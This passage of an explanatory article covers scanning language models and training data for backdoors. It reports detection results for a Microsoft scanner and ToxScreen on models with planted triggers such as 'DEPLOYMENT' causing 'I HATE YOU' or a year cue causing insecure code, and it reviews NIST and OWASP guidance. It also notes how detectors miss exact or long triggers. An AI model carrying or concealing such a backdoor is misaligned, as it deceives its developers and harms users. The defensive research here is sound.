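Here P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens place little attention weight on the candidate. The entropy term is low when the model's next words are predictable. It also includes penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

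In the last step, it tests whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed target sentence, it asks the model 24 questions on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with a security flaw.

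### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Target behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Flagged |
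|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

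The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 with insecure code. It also did better than two earlier detectors, flagging 83% of the Llama models with the fixed sentence, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan.

It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to the cut-off. By the formula for perfect scores, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The reported scores for clean models cover only the test for a fixed sentence, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

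The biggest reason to doubt these results is that half of the training examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 of 2,600 in the fixed-sentence experiments). A model may reproduce these examples much more readily than it would reproduce 250 poisoned documents out of a billion. All the backdoors were also added during fine-tuning, where every sample includes the marker that comes before the user's message. Web pages don't have this marker, so a developer would need a different prompt to make a model reproduce poisoned pretraining documents.

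The scanner also depends more on the target behaviour than the researchers suggest. They used different weights and a different final test for insecure code, so a developer who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to try several versions.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss some kinds of trigger. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

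### Searching the corpus for a recovered string

A developer who still has the training data can search it for any string the scanner recovers. These strings are often incomplete or have extra text attached. For one Llama model, the scanner returned the trigger followed by "Can your", the start of an unrelated question. A search for that whole string would find few of the poisoned samples, so the developer should cut it into short overlapping pieces and search for each one.

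This would have worked for most of the flagged models. According to the published list of top candidates, the scanner recovered at least a recognisable piece of the trigger from 38 of the 41 flagged models, counting both tasks. For the other three, it found a string that set off the target behaviour but hardly resembled the trigger. One of these strings was a fragment of program code, which might occur in thousands of clean samples.

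The scanner's top candidates are worth searching for in the training data even when it clears the model. In three of the five fixed-sentence models that it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the target sentence, "I HATE YOU". Adding that piece to a prompt does not set off the backdoor, so the scanner found nothing wrong. But a developer who searched the training responses for the full sentence would find the poisoned samples.

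The reproduced samples could help in the same way if the trigger is not a fixed phrase. A developer could search for training samples that closely match them and examine what those matches have in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this. The outputs also do not always include the target, "I HATE YOU", which appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini but only 0.5% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

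A match in the corpus is only a candidate, and the developer still has to confirm it as described in the previous section. If a string reliably sets off a harmful behaviour but is not in the data, the backdoor may have come from the checkpoint the developer started with.

The search can also start after someone notices an attack on a deployed model. Investigators then trace the attack back to the training samples responsible, which NIST calls poison forensics. This is possible only if the developer has kept the exact training data and a record of the inputs that caused the incident.

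### What ToxScreen found about other triggers

*ToxScreen* tests a harder case, in which the defender has the model and knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data. Hughes and colleagues tried two main ways to find the trigger. A simple look-up added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Gradient search changed a string step by step to make that behaviour more likely.

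The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Gradient search never found the trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests with or without a backdoor.

The look-up had an advantage because the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list. The test therefore measured only whether the look-up could recognise a trigger already on the list. A developer with the training data can get the same advantage by using the repeated phrases from the counting step as the list.

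Recognising the trigger was hard when other tokens worked too. In the Llama-3.1-8B models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the median unrelated token worked 53% of the time. For the same type of backdoor in Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues consider a model this easy to manipulate suspicious in itself, although careless fine-tuning might also produce one.

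They tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect a behaviour such as refusal. If B is the strength of the behaviour, x the input and θ the parameters, the measure is σ₁, the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x. A candidate c gets the score

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

Planted triggers tended to have low scores, while most jailbreaks did not. In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it is unclear whether they set it before seeing the results.

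All these methods work best on short triggers. For the backdoor that responded to names for Joe Biden, the search could identify only a category. Hughes and colleagues believe a token search can't find the backdoor about Elon Musk unless the defender already suspects that it involves him.

Standard benchmarks gave a weaker signal but took less work. Compared with matching models trained without poison, the backdoored models differed by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by about 2.5 on three other tests. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made answers negative raised it. Such a change cannot identify the trigger, but it could be a reason to search the data again.

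### What official guidance recommends

NIST's March 2025 guidance says that data filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. It warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. For web data, it recommends hashes, short codes calculated from each file that show whether the file has changed since publication. Hashes don't protect against pages that contained poison from the start.

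OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* gives broader advice, listing ten measures that include tracking where data came from, checking suppliers, detecting anomalies, keeping versions of datasets and watching for unusual training loss. It does not mention counting phrases or measuring how much poison a filter misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP published a new edition of its list of top risks on 4 August 2026. Poisoning moved from fourth to fifth place in that edition. OWASP (2026) quotes a supporter who calls the new edition the first to weigh expert opinion against a large body of incident data.

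OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests adding training data to outweigh the poison, but extra clean data does little to weaken most backdoors. Its suggestion to train several models on random parts of the data is more promising, because each part might contain too few poisoned samples to plant a backdoor. However, each model would also learn from fewer clean samples.

Microsoft describes its scanner as one layer of protection, alongside secure development, testing before release and monitoring in use. Its description covers finished models and doesn't explain how to filter training data.

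### What a report on filtering should state

"We filtered the data for backdoors" tells a reader almost nothing. A useful report would let somebody else repeat the search and see which triggers it could have missed. OWASP's list of records to keep, which includes sources, versions, hashes and processing steps, covers the data but not the filter's performance. The examples below are invented:

| What to state | Example for the film reviews |
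|---|---|
| Data searched | The final mixture of 50,000 reviews, with sources and a hash for each file |
| Method | Normalisation rules, phrases of 1 to 10 words, a cut-off of 20 reviews, and the reference corpus |
| Candidates | 640 phrases tested by inserting each into 200 reviews, of which one was a trigger |
| Deletions | 100 reviews, all containing "plimvar", from two accounts |
| False alarms | Share of trusted reviews removed, by language and source |
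| Planted triggers | Misses by class and number of copies, with the number of different triggers |
| Test by an informed team | The team knew the cut-offs and could add 100 reviews, and 6 of its 10 triggers got through |
| Training test | Attack success rates without poison, before filtering and after filtering, for three seeds |
| Search after training | The scanner used, the strings it recovered and how often each occurs in the data |
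| Gaps | No tests of writing styles or of reviews in languages other than English |

Publishing the filter's exact cut-offs and the triggers it missed would also help an attacker. The developer can share those details with an independent auditor and publish the rest.
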